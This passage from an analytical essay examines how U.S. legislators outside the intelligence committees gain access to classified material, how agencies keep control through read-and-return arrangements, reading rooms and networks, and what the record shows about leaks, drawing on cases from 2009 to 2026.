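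Excluding advisers harms a legislator's judgment more than forbidding notes or copies. Rockefeller remembered the surveillance briefing well enough to write about it the same day, but he could not have learned from notes or a copy whether the program was legal or how it worked.

Legislators could have advisers without many more people being told. If each member of the Gang of Eight brought a personal adviser, the number of people told in Congress would rise from eight to 16. If all eight shared two experts, one in law and one in the relevant technology, it would rise to ten. The experts would have to work for Congress, because an adviser supplied by the agency could explain its program but would have little reason to challenge it.

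## What happened when more legislators were let in

Opponents of wider access object on practical grounds that legislators outside the intelligence committees will not read what the committees offer them, and that they will leak it. These objections are in tension, since people cannot reveal the contents of a document they never open, but each could be true of different documents.

The House committee has opened documents to every representative on several occasions, and it has approved many individual requests to read others. These cases differ too much in their documents, politics and reading conditions to serve as an experiment, but they can still show whether either objection holds as a general rule.

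### Two papers on telephone records

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the National Security Agency began collecting records of Americans' telephone calls in bulk. The records showed which numbers had been in contact, when and for how long, but not what the callers said. The government later based the program on section 215 of the USA PATRIOT Act, which Congress had to renew periodically. Most legislators could not tell from its text what they were renewing.

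In September 2009 Silvestre Reyes, the Texas Democrat who then chaired the House committee, asked for a document that would explain the program. The Department of Justice (2009) sent a five-page classified paper on 14 December and agreed that all members of Congress should have access to the information before they voted. According to the paper, the companies that received court orders had to hand over records of "substantially all" the calls they handled. The department attached conditions:

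- Only members of Congress and cleared staff of the intelligence committee, the Judiciary Committee and the party leadership could read the paper, so members could not bring their personal aides.
- They had to read it in a secure room in the committee's offices, during a limited period.
- Nobody could photocopy it, and members' notes had to stay in the room.
- Committee staff would be present throughout, and executive branch officials would be nearby at set times to answer questions.

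Both committees made the paper available, according to a government white paper quoted in Techdirt's *White House Knew That Mike Rogers Withheld Details Of NSA Surveillance*. The letters inviting members to read it are dated 23 February 2010 in the Senate and 24 February in the House, the day before the House voted for renewal. A representative who first heard of the paper from the letter had about a day to read it, and it is not known how many representatives read it.

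The paper disclosed the main fact, that the collection covered nearly everyone, and it acknowledged "technical compliance problems". But readers could not test its claim that the program was an important tool against terrorism. In January 2014 a federal privacy board with access to classified files reported that it had found no case in which the telephone program made a concrete difference to a counterterrorism investigation involving a threat to the United States.

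The Department of Justice (2011) sent both committees an updated version on 2 February 2011, on the same conditions. The Senate committee shared it with other senators, but the House committee, by then chaired by Mike Rogers, a Michigan Republican, did not share it with other representatives. The *Washington Post* reported this two years later, in an article that Equipo Nizkor reprinted as *House panel withheld document on NSA surveillance program from members* (2013).

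The committee had invited all 435 representatives to classified briefings instead. Its spokeswoman, Susan Phalen, argued that the briefings covered everything in the paper in more detail and that officials were there to answer questions. She also pointed out that some of the committee's critics had not attended, as Benton's *House Intel panel blasts critics who skipped NSA briefings* reported. Justin Amash, a Michigan Republican first elected in 2010, replied that questioning the officials was "like a game of 20 questions", because members who did not know about the program would not know what to ask.

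The committee could have offered both the five-page paper and a briefing, though Phalen may have been right that a good briefing explains more. Amash also thought the paper lacked detail, but he wanted it as a starting point for questions.

Phalen would not say whether the committee had voted to withhold the paper or Rogers had decided alone. A vote may not have been necessary, because the committee's rules did not require one to withhold a document. Hyde (1989) explained in *Representative Henry Hyde's Statement on Changes in Rule 48* that the rules required a roll-call vote before the committee gave outside members classified information.

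The omission mattered later, when the administration defended the program in public by arguing that Congress had known about the collection when it renewed the law. As emptywheel pointed out, most of the 93 representatives first elected in 2010 had not been notified. The House renewed section 215 in May 2011 by 250 votes to 153, so 49 supporters would have had to switch sides to defeat it. Nobody knows whether reading the paper would have changed that many votes. In July 2013, weeks after Edward Snowden exposed the program, an amendment to end the bulk collection failed by only 12 votes. But by then representatives were also responding to public anger, which a paper kept in a locked room would not have caused.

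Neither paper is known to have leaked. The government published redacted copies of both in July 2013, after Snowden's disclosures had revealed the main secret. According to Lawfare, the administration had also offered all members a similar paper on a different surveillance law. That paper described changes the government had made after a judge on the secret surveillance court objected to part of its collection, so these papers could include information unfavorable to the agencies.

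### The requests from Griffith and Grayson

Snowden's disclosures prompted two representatives to ask the House committee for more information. Morgan Griffith, a Virginia Republican, asked for the surveillance court's orders. Alan Grayson, a Florida Democrat, asked for court opinions and for documents on PRISM, a program that collected internet communications from American companies.

Peterson (2013) reported in *NSA info withheld from members of Congress* that the committee refused Grayson's request by voice vote. A voice vote does not record how each member voted. The committee then told Grayson that its discussion of his request was classified. Griffith was allowed to review information, but his spokesperson said it took more than 100 days.

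Jim Langevin, a Rhode Island Democrat on the committee, told a town hall meeting in August 2013 that the two men could not have some of what they wanted because "they're not cleared to do it", and that giving them access might compromise security. The Intercept's *In New Video, Congressman Explains Why His Fellow Lawmakers Couldn't Be Trusted* (2015) published the recording. Langevin's first reason was wrong, since representatives do not need clearances. He also admitted he could not remember what they had asked for.

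Grayson blamed the refusal on a speech he made on the House floor in June 2013, in which he displayed agency slides that newspapers had already published. The committee might reasonably have worried about this, because a document remains classified after a newspaper prints it. But the slides contained nothing new to readers of the *Guardian*, and refusing access because of the speech would have punished Grayson for taking part in a public debate. The committee never gave an official reason, so it is hard to tell whether it was protecting secrets or retaliating against him.

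### The 28 pages on foreign support for the hijackers

In December 2002 the two intelligence committees finished a joint inquiry into the September 11 attacks. When the report came out in July 2003, the George W. Bush administration withheld an entire section on possible foreign support for the hijackers, which became known as the 28 pages.

Much of the substance came out within days. The Los Angeles Times' *Report Links Saudi Government to 9/11 Hijackers, Sources Say* described allegations about two Saudi men in San Diego, including that one received at least $3,000 a month from Saudi officials. Dawn's *Saudi agents knew hijackers* (2003) relayed a similar *New York Times* account from people who had seen the report.

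Forty-six senators asked Bush to declassify the section. The Senate committee heard testimony about it in September 2003 and then decided not to pursue its release, according to Secrecy News' *SSCI Won't Seek Declass of "27 Pages" on 9/11* (2003).

The text stayed secret for another 13 years, but representatives could apply to the House committee to read it. Thomas Massie, a Kentucky Republican, described the conditions in The District Sentinel's *Rep. Massie Says Lawmakers Need to Read Classified 28 Pages*. He had to make an appointment because the committee had only one copy. Someone then escorted him to a soundproof room three floors underground, where he could not take notes.

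At first, few representatives asked to read the pages. From late 2013 Massie, Walter Jones of North Carolina and Stephen Lynch of Massachusetts urged colleagues to read them and to support a resolution calling for their release. The Hill's *Lawmakers rush to read 9/11 pages* gives the committee's count of about 25 requests in 2013 and 2014. *Report Confirms Very Low 28-Pages Readership on Capitol Hill*, a post on a website that campaigned for release, gives an earlier committee figure of "more than 30". By either figure, fewer than one in ten representatives had asked.

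Demand then grew quickly. *The Hill* reported that the committee received 72 requests between January 2015 and the spring of 2016 and granted them all. If each came from a different member, about one in six representatives had asked. The committee noticed a jump in requests after the television program *60 Minutes* covered the pages in April 2016. Neither the text nor the trip to the basement to read it had changed, so publicity and the growing prospect of release probably caused the increase.

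Grayson was again the only member reported to have been refused. The committee voted 8 to 4 along party lines on 1 December 2014 to turn him down, according to *Florida congressman denied access to censored pages from Congress' 9/11 report* (Christensen, 2014). On the same day it unanimously approved requests from 11 other representatives to read classified documents, though not necessarily the censored pages. Grayson accused Rogers of telling the committee that Grayson's 2013 speech had revealed classified information, without mentioning that the information came from a newspaper. Rogers did not respond to the reporter.

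Legislators who read the pages spoke about them publicly without revealing the details. Jones (2015), in *Declassify 28 Pages of Joint Inquiry Report of 9/11 Attacks*, told the House that he could not divulge the contents but could say that they "deal with relationships". Massie said he had to stop every few pages to rethink his view of history. Such statements broke no obvious rule, and they put pressure on the administration, which had begun a declassification review in 2014 after Jones and Lynch inquired. But the public could not check whether the statements were accurate.

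The Obama administration declassified most of the section in July 2016, and the House Intelligence Committee voted on 15 July to publish it (Congressional Record, *Daily Digest*, 2016). In the committee's *Intel Committee Publishes Declassified 28 Pages* (2016), Devin Nunes, the Republican chairman, described the contents as "unverified leads" that the agencies had since investigated. Adam Schiff, the ranking Democrat, said that investigators had never found enough evidence to support the allegations, and that "the reality is less damaging than the uncertainty". Senator Richard Blumenthal of Connecticut still thought the pages contained enough to "raise serious concerns" (Fortune, 2016).

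This was a success for outside members in one respect, because a few of them read a document, concluded that it did not need to be secret and helped to get it published lawfully. They were less reliable about what it proved. The pages contained suspicions from early in an investigation, and a reader with a single copy, no notes and no adviser could not easily find out what later investigators had concluded about them.

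### The memo on the surveillance of Carter Page

In 2016 and 2017 the FBI obtained secret court orders to monitor Carter Page, a former adviser to Donald Trump's presidential campaign. Republican staff on the House committee wrote a four-page classified memo arguing that the FBI and the Justice Department had misled the court, partly by relying on research that Trump's opponents had paid for.

On 18 January 2018 the House Intelligence Committee voted to let every representative read the memo. The committee's minority (2018) complained that Republicans had forced a surprise vote during a meeting on other business. Representatives went to a secure room in the Capitol basement to read it that evening and the next day, according to BuzzFeed News' *Republican Memo Is Newest Shot In The Partisan Battle*. The Washington Examiner (2018) reported that they could not take the memo away.

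In this case, members outside the committee were clearly interested. By Friday, 65 House Republicans had signed a letter asking for the memo's release. Mark Meadows, a North Carolina Republican, posted online that what he had read was "absolutely shocking". By 24 January, the Department of Justice (2018) understood that "many members" of the House had seen the memo.

Far fewer legislators saw the evidence. The department had given the committee more than 1,000 pages of classified documents. According to The Hill's *Nunes still hasn't read unredacted FISA documents he requested*, about 30 legislators from both chambers read the applications for surveillance of Page, in private reading rooms that the department set up. Most of them sat on the House committee. Nunes, whose staff had written the memo, left the reading to his colleague Trey Gowdy.

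The House committee's majority opened the memo to all 435 representatives but kept it from the people best able to check it. The committee refused copies to the FBI, the Justice Department and the staff of Richard Burr, the Republican chairman of the Senate committee, according to a CNN report quoted in emptywheel's *The Increasing Panic Surrounding the Nunes Extraordinarily Reckless Plan to Release Memo* (2018). Executive officials usually cite security when they keep a document from Congress, but here a committee kept its own document from the agencies whose secrets it contained.

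The committee met again on 29 January, with twelve Republicans and nine Democrats present (House Intelligence Committee, *Business Meeting*, 2018). The majority voted to publish its own memo but not a Democratic rebuttal, although representatives could read the rebuttal in the committee's secure rooms (News On 6, 2018). Schiff called this the first vote to "politicize" declassification in his ten years or so on the committee (House Intelligence Committee, *Rep. Schiff Availability After Vote to Release Nunes Memo*, 2018).

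Trump approved publication, and the memo came out on 2 February with a White House letter. The Daily Herald's *Read full text of Republican memo on surveillance abuses* (2018) includes both. On 5 February the committee voted unanimously to release the Democratic rebuttal, according to CBS News' *House Intel votes to release Democratic rebuttal memo*. A redacted version came out on 24 February, so for three weeks the public could read only the Republican memo.

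Neither memo held up fully. In December 2019 the Justice Department's inspector general identified 17 significant errors or omissions in the applications, which weakened the Democrats' defense of them. He also found no documentary or testimonial evidence that political bias had led the FBI to open its investigations, and this undercut much of what Republicans had drawn from their memo. A representative who read either memo in January 2018 would have learned more about a party's argument than about the surveillance.

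### The Russian space weapon

On 13 February 2024 the House committee voted 23 to 1 to let all representatives read intelligence about what its leaders called a "destabilizing foreign military capability". Representatives could read it in the committee's secure room over the next three days. The chairman, Mike Turner of Ohio, and the ranking Democrat, Jim Himes, announced this in a letter to colleagues.

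On 14 February Turner also issued a public statement asking President Biden to declassify everything about a "serious national security threat". Within hours, news organizations reported, citing anonymous sources, that the threat was a Russian anti-satellite weapon with a nuclear connection. The White House confirmed the next day that Russia was developing an anti-satellite weapon but had not deployed it. Himes said the matter was serious but no cause for panic. The Senate committee's leaders, who had been following the subject, warned that disclosure could endanger the sources behind the intelligence.

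It never became clear how many representatives read the material or whether any of them leaked it. National security reporters in Washington learned from Turner's statement that there was a secret, and they could ask officials, committee staff and legislators who knew what it was. The secret might have lasted longer if Turner had written only to his colleagues, though a letter to 435 offices tends to reach reporters too.

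By May 2024 American officials were openly describing a Russian satellite designed to carry a nuclear weapon, so the government had come to see some advantage in publicity. The original disclosure may still have led to the loss of a source, but outsiders would be unlikely to learn of it.

### How much outside members read

Outside members do sometimes use their access. They came quickly when a document was in the news and useful to their party, as the Page memo was. They were slow to read the 28 pages, even though three colleagues had been recommending them for more than a year, and came in larger numbers only after television covered the subject. In 2011 they could not have read the phone-records paper, because the committee never told them it was available.

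This pattern is not very encouraging, because most classified documents never appear on television. Members outside the committee may not read a report on a badly run program because they have never heard of it. A committee that wants them to read something probably has to announce it, describe it in unclassified terms and give them more than a day before the vote.

The public records contain too little for a firmer answer. The House Intelligence Committee publishes some votes on access, including one in December 2016 on a request from Mick Mulvaney, a South Carolina Republican, with the names of those in favor. But a vote to grant access does not show whether the member then used it. In 1988, Frederick Kaiser, a specialist at the Congressional Research Service (CRS), published a study of access to the House committee's information. CRS still cites the study as background, but its guide does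 not give the number of requests Kaiser found or their outcomes.

### What became public, and how

The four cases fit the fear of leaks only in part:

| Material | Opened to outside members | Became public | How |
|---|---|---|---|
| First phone-records paper | February 2010 | June and July 2013 | A contractor exposed the program, then the government published the paper |
| The 28 pages | On request, mostly from 2013 | August 2003 and July 2016 | Anonymous sources described them, then the government declassified them |
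| Carter Page memo | January 2018 | February 2018 | The committee voted to publish and the president approved |
| Russian space weapon | February 2024 | February 2024 | Anonymous sources described it, then the White House confirmed it |

Only the last could be a leak by a member outside the committee soon after it opened its files. The sources for the 2003 articles spoke a decade before most outside members applied to read the 28 pages. The Page memo shows a different risk, which is that opening a document to the whole House can be the first step in a campaign to publish it.

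Most legislators accused of disclosing secrets have also been people who already had access. The clearest exception is Michael Harrington, a Massachusetts Democrat. In 1974 he read secret testimony about CIA operations in Chile in the files of the House Armed Services Committee, on which he did not sit, and described it in letters to colleagues. The story then reached the *New York Times*, though nobody established that Harrington had given it to the paper. The Armed Services Committee cut off his access the next year. The House ethics committee dropped the case because the hearing where the testimony was given had not met the formal requirements for a closed session.

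Other cases involved committee members or leaders:

- **Patrick Leahy** left the Senate committee in 1987 after showing a reporter a draft report on the Iran-Contra affair. The draft was unclassified, but the committee had decided not to publish it.
- **Jim Wright**, the Speaker of the House, told reporters in 1988 that CIA officials had testified to provoking the government of Nicaragua. The House did not discipline him for it.
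- **Robert Torricelli**, a member of the House committee, revealed in 1995 that a Guatemalan officer linked to two killings had been on the CIA's payroll. The ethics committee found the secrecy rules too unclear to justify punishing him.
- **Richard Shelby** came under investigation over a 2002 leak of intercepted messages when he was the Senate committee's vice chairman. He denied being the source, and the Senate ethics committee closed its inquiry in 2005 without taking action.

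These cases do not prove that outside members are more discreet. Committee members know far more secrets, reporters call them more often, and outside members have had few chances to leak. Still, this record gives the House more reason to worry about disclosures by its committee and its leaders than by occasional visitors. In November 1989, when the House debated its Speaker's right to the committee's information, one opponent claimed that 12 years of adjusting the committee had not stopped "the flow of damaging leaks", according to the Congressional Record's *Speaker's Access to Intelligence Meetings and Information* (1989).

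Staff can be a risk as well. James Wolfe, the Senate committee's security director, spent almost three decades in charge of the classified documents the committee received. He went to prison for lying to the FBI, and prosecutors showed that he had passed on nonpublic information about committee business. His case illustrates the risk of concentrating custody in one trusted person, and has little to do with how many legislators may read a document.

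Outside members have also broken the rules of a secure facility. On 23 October 2019 about two dozen House Republicans, several of whom had no right to attend, pushed into the House committee's facility, where investigators were about to question a Defense Department official for the impeachment inquiry. Some carried mobile phones, which are banned there because a compromised phone can record or transmit what happens nearby. The intrusion delayed the testimony by about five hours.

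No classified document is known to have leaked as a result, and no legislator was publicly disciplined. The legislators were protesting against closed hearings, so their behavior is weak evidence of how someone would treat a document they had applied to read. The episode is better evidence of how rules are enforced against legislators, which depends on their colleagues.

### Why leaks are hard to trace

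Newspapers describe their sources for secrets too vaguely for a reliable count by branch. The 2003 *Los Angeles Times* article cited "U.S. officials", a "senior law enforcement official" and "sources familiar with the document". Some of these people criticized the withheld section as inaccurate, so they probably worked for the agencies it embarrassed. Those who called it damning could have worked in either branch. A researcher who counted every "official" as a member of the executive branch and every "source" as a legislator would get a precise count supported by little evidence.

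Timing is not much better as evidence of who leaked. On 10 January 2017, Nunes (2017) announced in *Making Available a Classified Intelligence Report to Members of the House* that the committee had voted to let all representatives read a classified report on Russian activity during the 2016 election. That same day CNN, citing officials who knew about the briefings, revealed that intelligence chiefs had given Trump a summary of unverified allegations about him, attached to their briefing on the Russian activity. Someone looking only at the dates might have blamed the representatives who had just been given access, although officials in two administrations already knew about the summary.

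Investigations sometimes do better, but they take years and often fail to identify the leaker. The executive branch also runs most of them, which is a problem when its own staff are suspects. Officials may disclose secrets deliberately to win support for a policy, and their superiors have little reason to investigate those leaks.

Limiting briefings on the warrantless surveillance program did not keep it out of the press. The administration had briefed so few legislators that Senator Rockefeller felt unable to consult a lawyer, and his staff were not told. The *New York Times* exposed the program in December 2005, and a 2006 House of Representatives report described the leak investigation that followed. In 2008 Thomas Tamm, a former Justice Department lawyer, acknowledged that he had tipped off the newspaper.

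The largest known leaks of recent decades also came from people working for the executive branch. Chelsea Manning was a soldier, Snowden was a contractor and Jack Teixeira was in the Air National Guard. These cases weaken the argument for assuming that a leak probably came from Congress, as the administration did when it restricted what it shared with legislators after a leak in 2025. They don't show that legislators are less likely to leak, because the executive branch gives access to far more people and nobody knows the rate of leaks per person with access in either branch.

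All three copied large numbers of files, which the House committee's readers could not do. A supervised room with a single paper copy guards well against that kind of leak, however many legislators visit. But anyone who read that Russia was developing a nuclear anti-satellite weapon could remember it without notes. For secrets that short, the number of readers matters more than the rules of the room.

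## Documents that stay in the executive branch's hands

The intelligence committees can control a document only after an agency hands it over. An agency that worries about leaks from Congress can keep the document and let legislators read it on the agency's terms. The committee then has no copy to store or show to other members, and it must ask the agency to see the document again.

Agencies keep control of the documents they show Congress in three main ways. Under read-and-return, legislators hand the document back after reading it. With a reading room, legislators go to the agency's building and often have to use its computers. On a secure network, the agency posts files that people in Congress can open without traveling, but it chooses which files to post.

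The terms differ from case to case, but the agency usually controls most of them:

| | Read-and-return | Agency reading room | Secure network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies | The agency takes them all back | The agency decides whether readers may make any | The agency keeps the original, though readers may be able to print it |
| Notes | The agency can forbid them | The agency can forbid them or insist on its own paper | Mostly up to Congress, if readers use its own rooms |
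| Redactions | The agency | The agency | The agency |
| Log | The agency, unless the committee keeps its own | The agency, which can record every search | Probably whoever runs the network |
| Length of access | Usually one sitting | The room's opening hours | Until the agency removes the file |

### The complaint about Tulsi Gabbard

In February 2026, under a read-and-return arrangement, the Gang of Eight read a whistleblower complaint about Tulsi Gabbard, then the Director of National Intelligence. The whistleblower, an intelligence employee, alleged that someone had restricted a highly classified report for political purposes, and that an agency's lawyers had failed to report a possible crime for the same reason.

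Such complaints go first to the Inspector General of the Intelligence Community, a watchdog within the Director's office. If the inspector general does not find a complaint credible, the employee can still take it to the intelligence committees, but must first get the Director's instructions on how to do so securely. The law sets no deadline for giving those instructions, and in this case the Director was also the subject of the complaint.

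Most of the dates come from a letter to Gabbard's general counsel from Whistleblower Aid (2026), which represents the employee. The letter is advocacy, but it also quotes the inspector general's account to Congress. The date of Gabbard's approval comes from the Washington Examiner's *Complaint against Gabbard alleges DNI withheld classified info for 'political purposes'*.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
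| Mid-April 2025 | The employee files a one-page complaint with no compartmented material |
| 21 May | The employee completes the filing, adding compartmented evidence that investigators had requested |
| 4 June | The acting inspector general, Tamara Johnson, finds that the allegations would be an "urgent concern" if true, but cannot tell whether they are credible |
| 6 June | The employee asks to contact the committees, and the inspector general's office asks Gabbard's office for security instructions |
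| 9 June | After receiving new evidence, Johnson finds the first allegation not credible and still cannot assess the second |
| 21 November | The employee's lawyers ask Gabbard for the instructions |
| 30 January 2026 | Gabbard approves sending the complaint to Congress |
| 2 February | Johnson's successor, Christopher Fox, makes the complaint available to the Gang of Eight |

Officials delivered copies of the complaint by hand, took them back afterwards and allowed no notes. According to an Associated Press report in The Republic, some legislators' staff could also read it, so those leaders had someone to discuss it with.

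Fox defended the precautions, writing that only one earlier complaint of this kind, in 2020, had been so sensitive that someone had to carry it to Congress by hand. The agency behind the underlying intelligence report would ordinarily have limited it to oral briefings for the Gang of Eight, so letting the leaders read anything gave them more access than usual.

However, Mark Warner, the Senate committee's Democratic vice chairman, said the complaint they read was heavily redacted, according to *Republicans reject complaint about Gabbard as Democrats question time it took* (Klepper, 2026). Tom Cotton, the committee's Republican chairman, agreed with Johnson that the complaint did not appear credible and suspected a political motive. The employee's lawyer, Andrew Bakaj, replied that nobody could reasonably reach Cotton's conclusion from such a redacted text. Bakaj had only heard about the redactions.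 Cotton could also rely on Johnson's finding, but it covered only the first allegation.

#### The dispute over the delay

Warner accused Gabbard of trying to bury the complaint and argued that the law required her to send it within 21 days. Gabbard called this a lie. In the Washington Examiner's *Gabbard denies hiding whistleblower complaint*, she said she had never possessed the complaint and had first seen it about two weeks earlier, when she reviewed it to decide how to share it securely. She said the inspector general had kept it in a safe because the employee had put highly sensitive intelligence in the complaint itself. Whistleblower Aid disputes this last point, saying that the original page contained no compartmented material and that investigators asked for the rest.

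Gabbard is probably right that the 21-day deadline applies only to complaints that are both urgent and credible, since the statute provides a separate route for complaints that the inspector general does not find credible. But that route depended on instructions from her, and the inspector general's office had asked for them at least monthly since June.

According to Fox's letter, Gabbard said her acting general counsel had never told her about the request. Her office told the Associated Press that the complaint contained so much classified detail that it needed an extensive legal and security review. These explanations are hard to reconcile, unless her staff spent months on the review without telling her.

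#### The report behind the complaint

After reading the complaint, members of the Gang of Eight asked for the intelligence report it discussed. Gabbard's office replied that the agencies could not provide an unredacted version "due to the assertion of executive privilege". In a letter of 24 February, Senator Mark Warner and Jim Himes, the House committee's ranking Democrat, called this unprecedented for an intelligence report. They asked whether the president himself had asserted the privilege, and if not, who had. Warner's office published the letter as *Warner, Himes Demand Answers from DNI on Delayed Whistleblower Complaint* (2026).

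Executive privilege normally protects the deliberations of a president and senior advisers, which is a different reason to withhold a document than secrecy. If the agency would ordinarily have briefed the Gang of Eight on the report, its sensitivity alone does not explain why they could not see it. Warner and Himes also wrote that the employee still had no instructions for contacting the committees.

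A document handled this way may not appear in either committee's registry, because the registries cover documents in the committee's possession. If it doesn't appear, other committee members could not learn from the registry that the leaders had seen it. Without notes, the leaders also could not easily prove which passages officials had blacked out.

The committees could reduce this problem without keeping the document if staff recorded its title, date, page count and the length of each redaction before returning it. If an agency objected that even the title is sensitive, the committees could store the record in their own secure rooms, where they already keep registries of classified titles.

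### Reading rooms at the Justice Department

When the Justice Department set up its reading rooms for the Carter Page surveillance applications in 2018, it at first let only one House committee member from each party read them, Devin Nunes said in a television interview that February. Trey Gowdy read them for the Republicans and Adam Schiff for the Democrats. The department later admitted more readers.

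The narrow terms limited the number of people who could reveal the FBI's sources. But when the two parties published conflicting memos about the applications, most legislators had to decide which reader to believe. The public could not compare the memos with the applications until July 2018, when the department released a redacted version.

In February 2026 the department opened a reading room for a much larger, unclassified collection of records on the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. The Epstein Files Transparency Act of 2025 had required it to publish its unclassified records on him with limited redactions, mainly to protect victims. Legislators could see the published records with fewer redactions, but The Washington Times (2026) noted that they could not see anything the department had left out of the public release.

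Because the files were unclassified, the rules on clearances and compartments did not apply. The department's conditions were still stricter in some ways than those for many secrets:

- Legislators had to give 24 hours' notice and could visit only between 9 a.m. and 6 p.m. on weekdays, according to Axios' *Why Congress gets to see unredacted Epstein files* (2026).
- They could not bring staff or electronic devices.
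- They could take notes but not make electronic copies, as an Associated Press report in Newsday explained.
- They had to use one of four department computers, each with a personal login.

In a March letter to Attorney General Pam Bondi, three senior House Democrats, Raskin, Garcia and Jayapal (2026), complained that they also had to write their notes on loose sheets the department supplied. They could not bring their own paper or even printouts of the public versions, which made it harder to see which redactions the department had removed. They added that many pages were still redacted on the department's computers, some entirely.

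The letter estimated that checking all 3.5 million pages on four computers would take at least seven and a half years. That is about 50 pages an hour on each computer, a reasonable reading speed, if all four were in use throughout opening hours. Readers don't need to go through every page because the computers have a search function, but a search finds only what they think to look for and cannot find blacked-out names.

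#### The record of Jayapal's searches

Pramila Jayapal, a Washington Democrat, visited the room on Tuesday 10 February. About 23 hours later, Bondi testified to the House Judiciary Committee, on which Jayapal sits. Photographers captured a page in Bondi's binder titled "Jayapal Pramila Search History", which listed documents. *'Stop This Spying'* (Greene, 2026) reports that Jayapal confirmed the list matched her searches.

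The department had told legislators that it would log the dates and times of their visits. Its invitation did not mention searches, according to a February letter from House Oversight Committee Democrats (2026). Nancy Mace, a South Carolina Republican, also concluded that the department was tracking every document members opened, and said that one or two employees watched them read.

The department replied that it logs all searches on its systems to protect victims' information. It did not explain why Bondi had a copy of Jayapal's searches, according to ABC News' *Speaker Johnson calls DOJ surveillance of members reviewing unredacted Epstein files* (2026). Speaker Mike Johnson, a Republican, thought the tracking was inappropriate but guessed that it was "an oversight". Jim Jordan, the Republican chairman of the Judiciary Committee, was less sympathetic and pointed out that the department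 had earlier obtained Republican legislators' phone records during an investigation.

Logging can be justified, since a record of who had opened a file would help investigators if a victim's name leaked. The House Intelligence Committee also logs the documents it shows to outside members. The problem is who holds the log and how they use it. A list of searches shows what a legislator suspects and may ask next. In this case, the list reached the official the legislator was about to question, and it is hard to see how that protected any victim.

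Raskin and colleagues also alleged that the department kept records of legislators' handwritten notes. The evidence for this is weaker than for the searches, because they cited no document like the one in Bondi's binder. They asked for computers on Capitol grounds, access for selected committee staff and an end to all monitoring. A log held by Congress might have been a better compromise than no log, since it could help trace a leak without showing the department what its overseers were reading.

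In February, Jamie Raskin, the Judiciary Committee's top Democrat, asked the department's inspector general to investigate the alleged spying (Tucker and Durkin Richer, 2026, *Raskin accuses Justice Department of 'spying' on lawmakers reviewing Epstein files*). On 23 April the DOJ Office of the Inspector General (2026) announced an audit in response to a different request, which legislators had sent before the reading room opened. The audit's stated focus was how the department had found, released and redacted the files, Lybrand reported for CNN. The announcement did not mention the tracking of searches.

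### Secure networks and the Iran assessment

A secure network is more convenient for legislators than a reading room, but an agency can restrict access to it with less public notice. The executive branch shares classified reports with both chambers on a system called CAPNET. In June 2025 the Defense Intelligence Agency posted an early assessment there of the damage from American air strikes on Iran's nuclear sites.

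The assessment was posted on CAPNET late on Monday 23 June. CNN had reported parts of it by the next afternoon, and the *New York Times* followed. The reports suggested that the strikes had set back Iran's program by only a few months, while President Trump had described the sites as "obliterated". The administration then planned to post less on CAPNET, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2025). "There's no reason to do this again," an administration source told the outlet.

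The timing made Congress an obvious suspect, but people in the executive branch had written the assessment and could also have leaked it. The administration had not publicly blamed CAPNET when *Trump administration plans to limit classified info it shares with Congress* (Walsh, Pecorin and colleagues, 2025) reported on the plan. But in Axios' *Leaks are a problem* (2025), Johnson accused Democrats of offering classified documents for others to view and warned of "a price to pay". Chuck Schumer, the Senate's Democratic leader, asked what Trump was hiding.

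In a joint letter of 27 June, the House committee's two leaders, Crawford and Himes (2025), wrote that they knew of no evidence about who was responsible. They promised to review the committee's own controls and said they expected the agencies to keep sharing intelligence "in a complete and timely fashion", as the law requires.

The administration had a better argument in the assessment's provisional status than in the timing of the leak. Analysts had put the assessment together within 24 hours, mainly from satellite photographs, and an agency could reasonably fear that it would look final once it reached the press. But the analysts had marked their confidence as low, and the committees' members and staff regularly read uncertain intelligence. A cover note or a quick briefing would have dealt with the risk of misunderstanding. Instead, the administration postponed briefings for both chambers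 from Tuesday until Thursday and Friday.

It was unclear how much the administration intended to withhold, and outsiders would struggle to measure afterwards how much it had withheld. A committee can object when an agency refuses a request, but it may not know to request a report that the agency never posts. The agency can also argue that it has met its legal duty by briefing the committee orally.

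### The Senate study in a CIA building

For its investigation of CIA detention and interrogation, the Senate committee used a reading room and a computer network, both run by the CIA. Much of the public account comes from Feinstein's *CIA Detention and Interrogation Report* (2014), a Senate speech given on 11 March 2014. Dianne Feinstein, a California Democrat, had become the committee's chairman in 2009. She was defending her own staff, but the CIA's inspector general later confirmed many of the facts about the search of the committee's files.

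#### The agreement of 2009

In December 2007 the *New York Times* revealed that the CIA had destroyed videotapes of early interrogations. The agency's director, Michael Hayden, offered to let the committee read the cables describing the interrogations. Two staff members spent many months of nights and weekends reading them at the CIA, and found that the agency had treated prisoners far more harshly than it had told the committee. On 5 March 2009 the committee voted 14 to 1 for a full investigation.

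The committee wanted the documents in its own offices, as in earlier investigations. Leon Panetta, by then the CIA's director, proposed a secure site in northern Virginia. Feinstein and the Republican vice chairman, Kit Bond, accepted, subject to conditions that the two sides set out in letters. The CIA would provide a stand-alone computer system with a separate drive for the committee. Within the agency, only computer staff could access that drive, and they could not share what they saw with colleagues unless the committee authorized it.

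The CIA controlled which documents the committee's staff could see and which they could take away. Contractors read each of the 6.2 million pages several times before releasing them, to remove irrelevant documents and any that the president might want to withhold. The pages arrived without an index, so the staff asked for a search tool and saved or printed the documents they thought important. Before the staff took a CIA document back to the Senate, agency reviewers were supposed to check it and remove certain names and locations.

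#### The documents that disappeared

In May 2010 the staff noticed that they could no longer open some documents. CIA employees at the site first denied removing anything, then blamed computer contractors, and then claimed that the White House had ordered the removal, which the White House denied. Feinstein learned that the agency had withdrawn about 870 documents or pages in February and roughly 50 more in May. The CIA apologized on 17 May, and both the agency and the White House promised that it would not happen again.

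As Feinstein pointed out, the CIA could not have done this if the documents had been in the Senate. An agency may have a legitimate reason to correct a mistaken release, but it should ask for the document back. The committee found out only because its staff remembered which documents had been there.

#### The Panetta review

The two sides later fought over draft summaries known as the Panetta review. Panetta had asked CIA employees to summarize the documents going to the committee. The agency regarded the summaries as internal, privileged, and outside the material it had agreed to provide. The committee's staff found drafts in 2010 using the search tool. According to Feinstein, the drafts acknowledged serious wrongdoing by the CIA.

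It is not clear how they got there. Feinstein did not know whether the agency had provided them on purpose or by mistake, or whether a whistleblower had done it. The search tool may have been at fault. According to a passage quoted by emptywheel (2015), the CIA's inspector general found that the tool did not enforce access limits between 2009 and April 2013. A committee staff member warned the CIA in November 2012 that the tool was indexing the committee's own work, according to the same passage.

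Most of the drafts disappeared from the committee's side of the system, probably in 2010. In June 2013, the CIA formally disputed parts of the committee's 6,300-page study. Feinstein said the agency had admitted some of the disputed points in its own drafts. Committee staff then took printed portions of the drafts to the committee's secure offices in the Senate.

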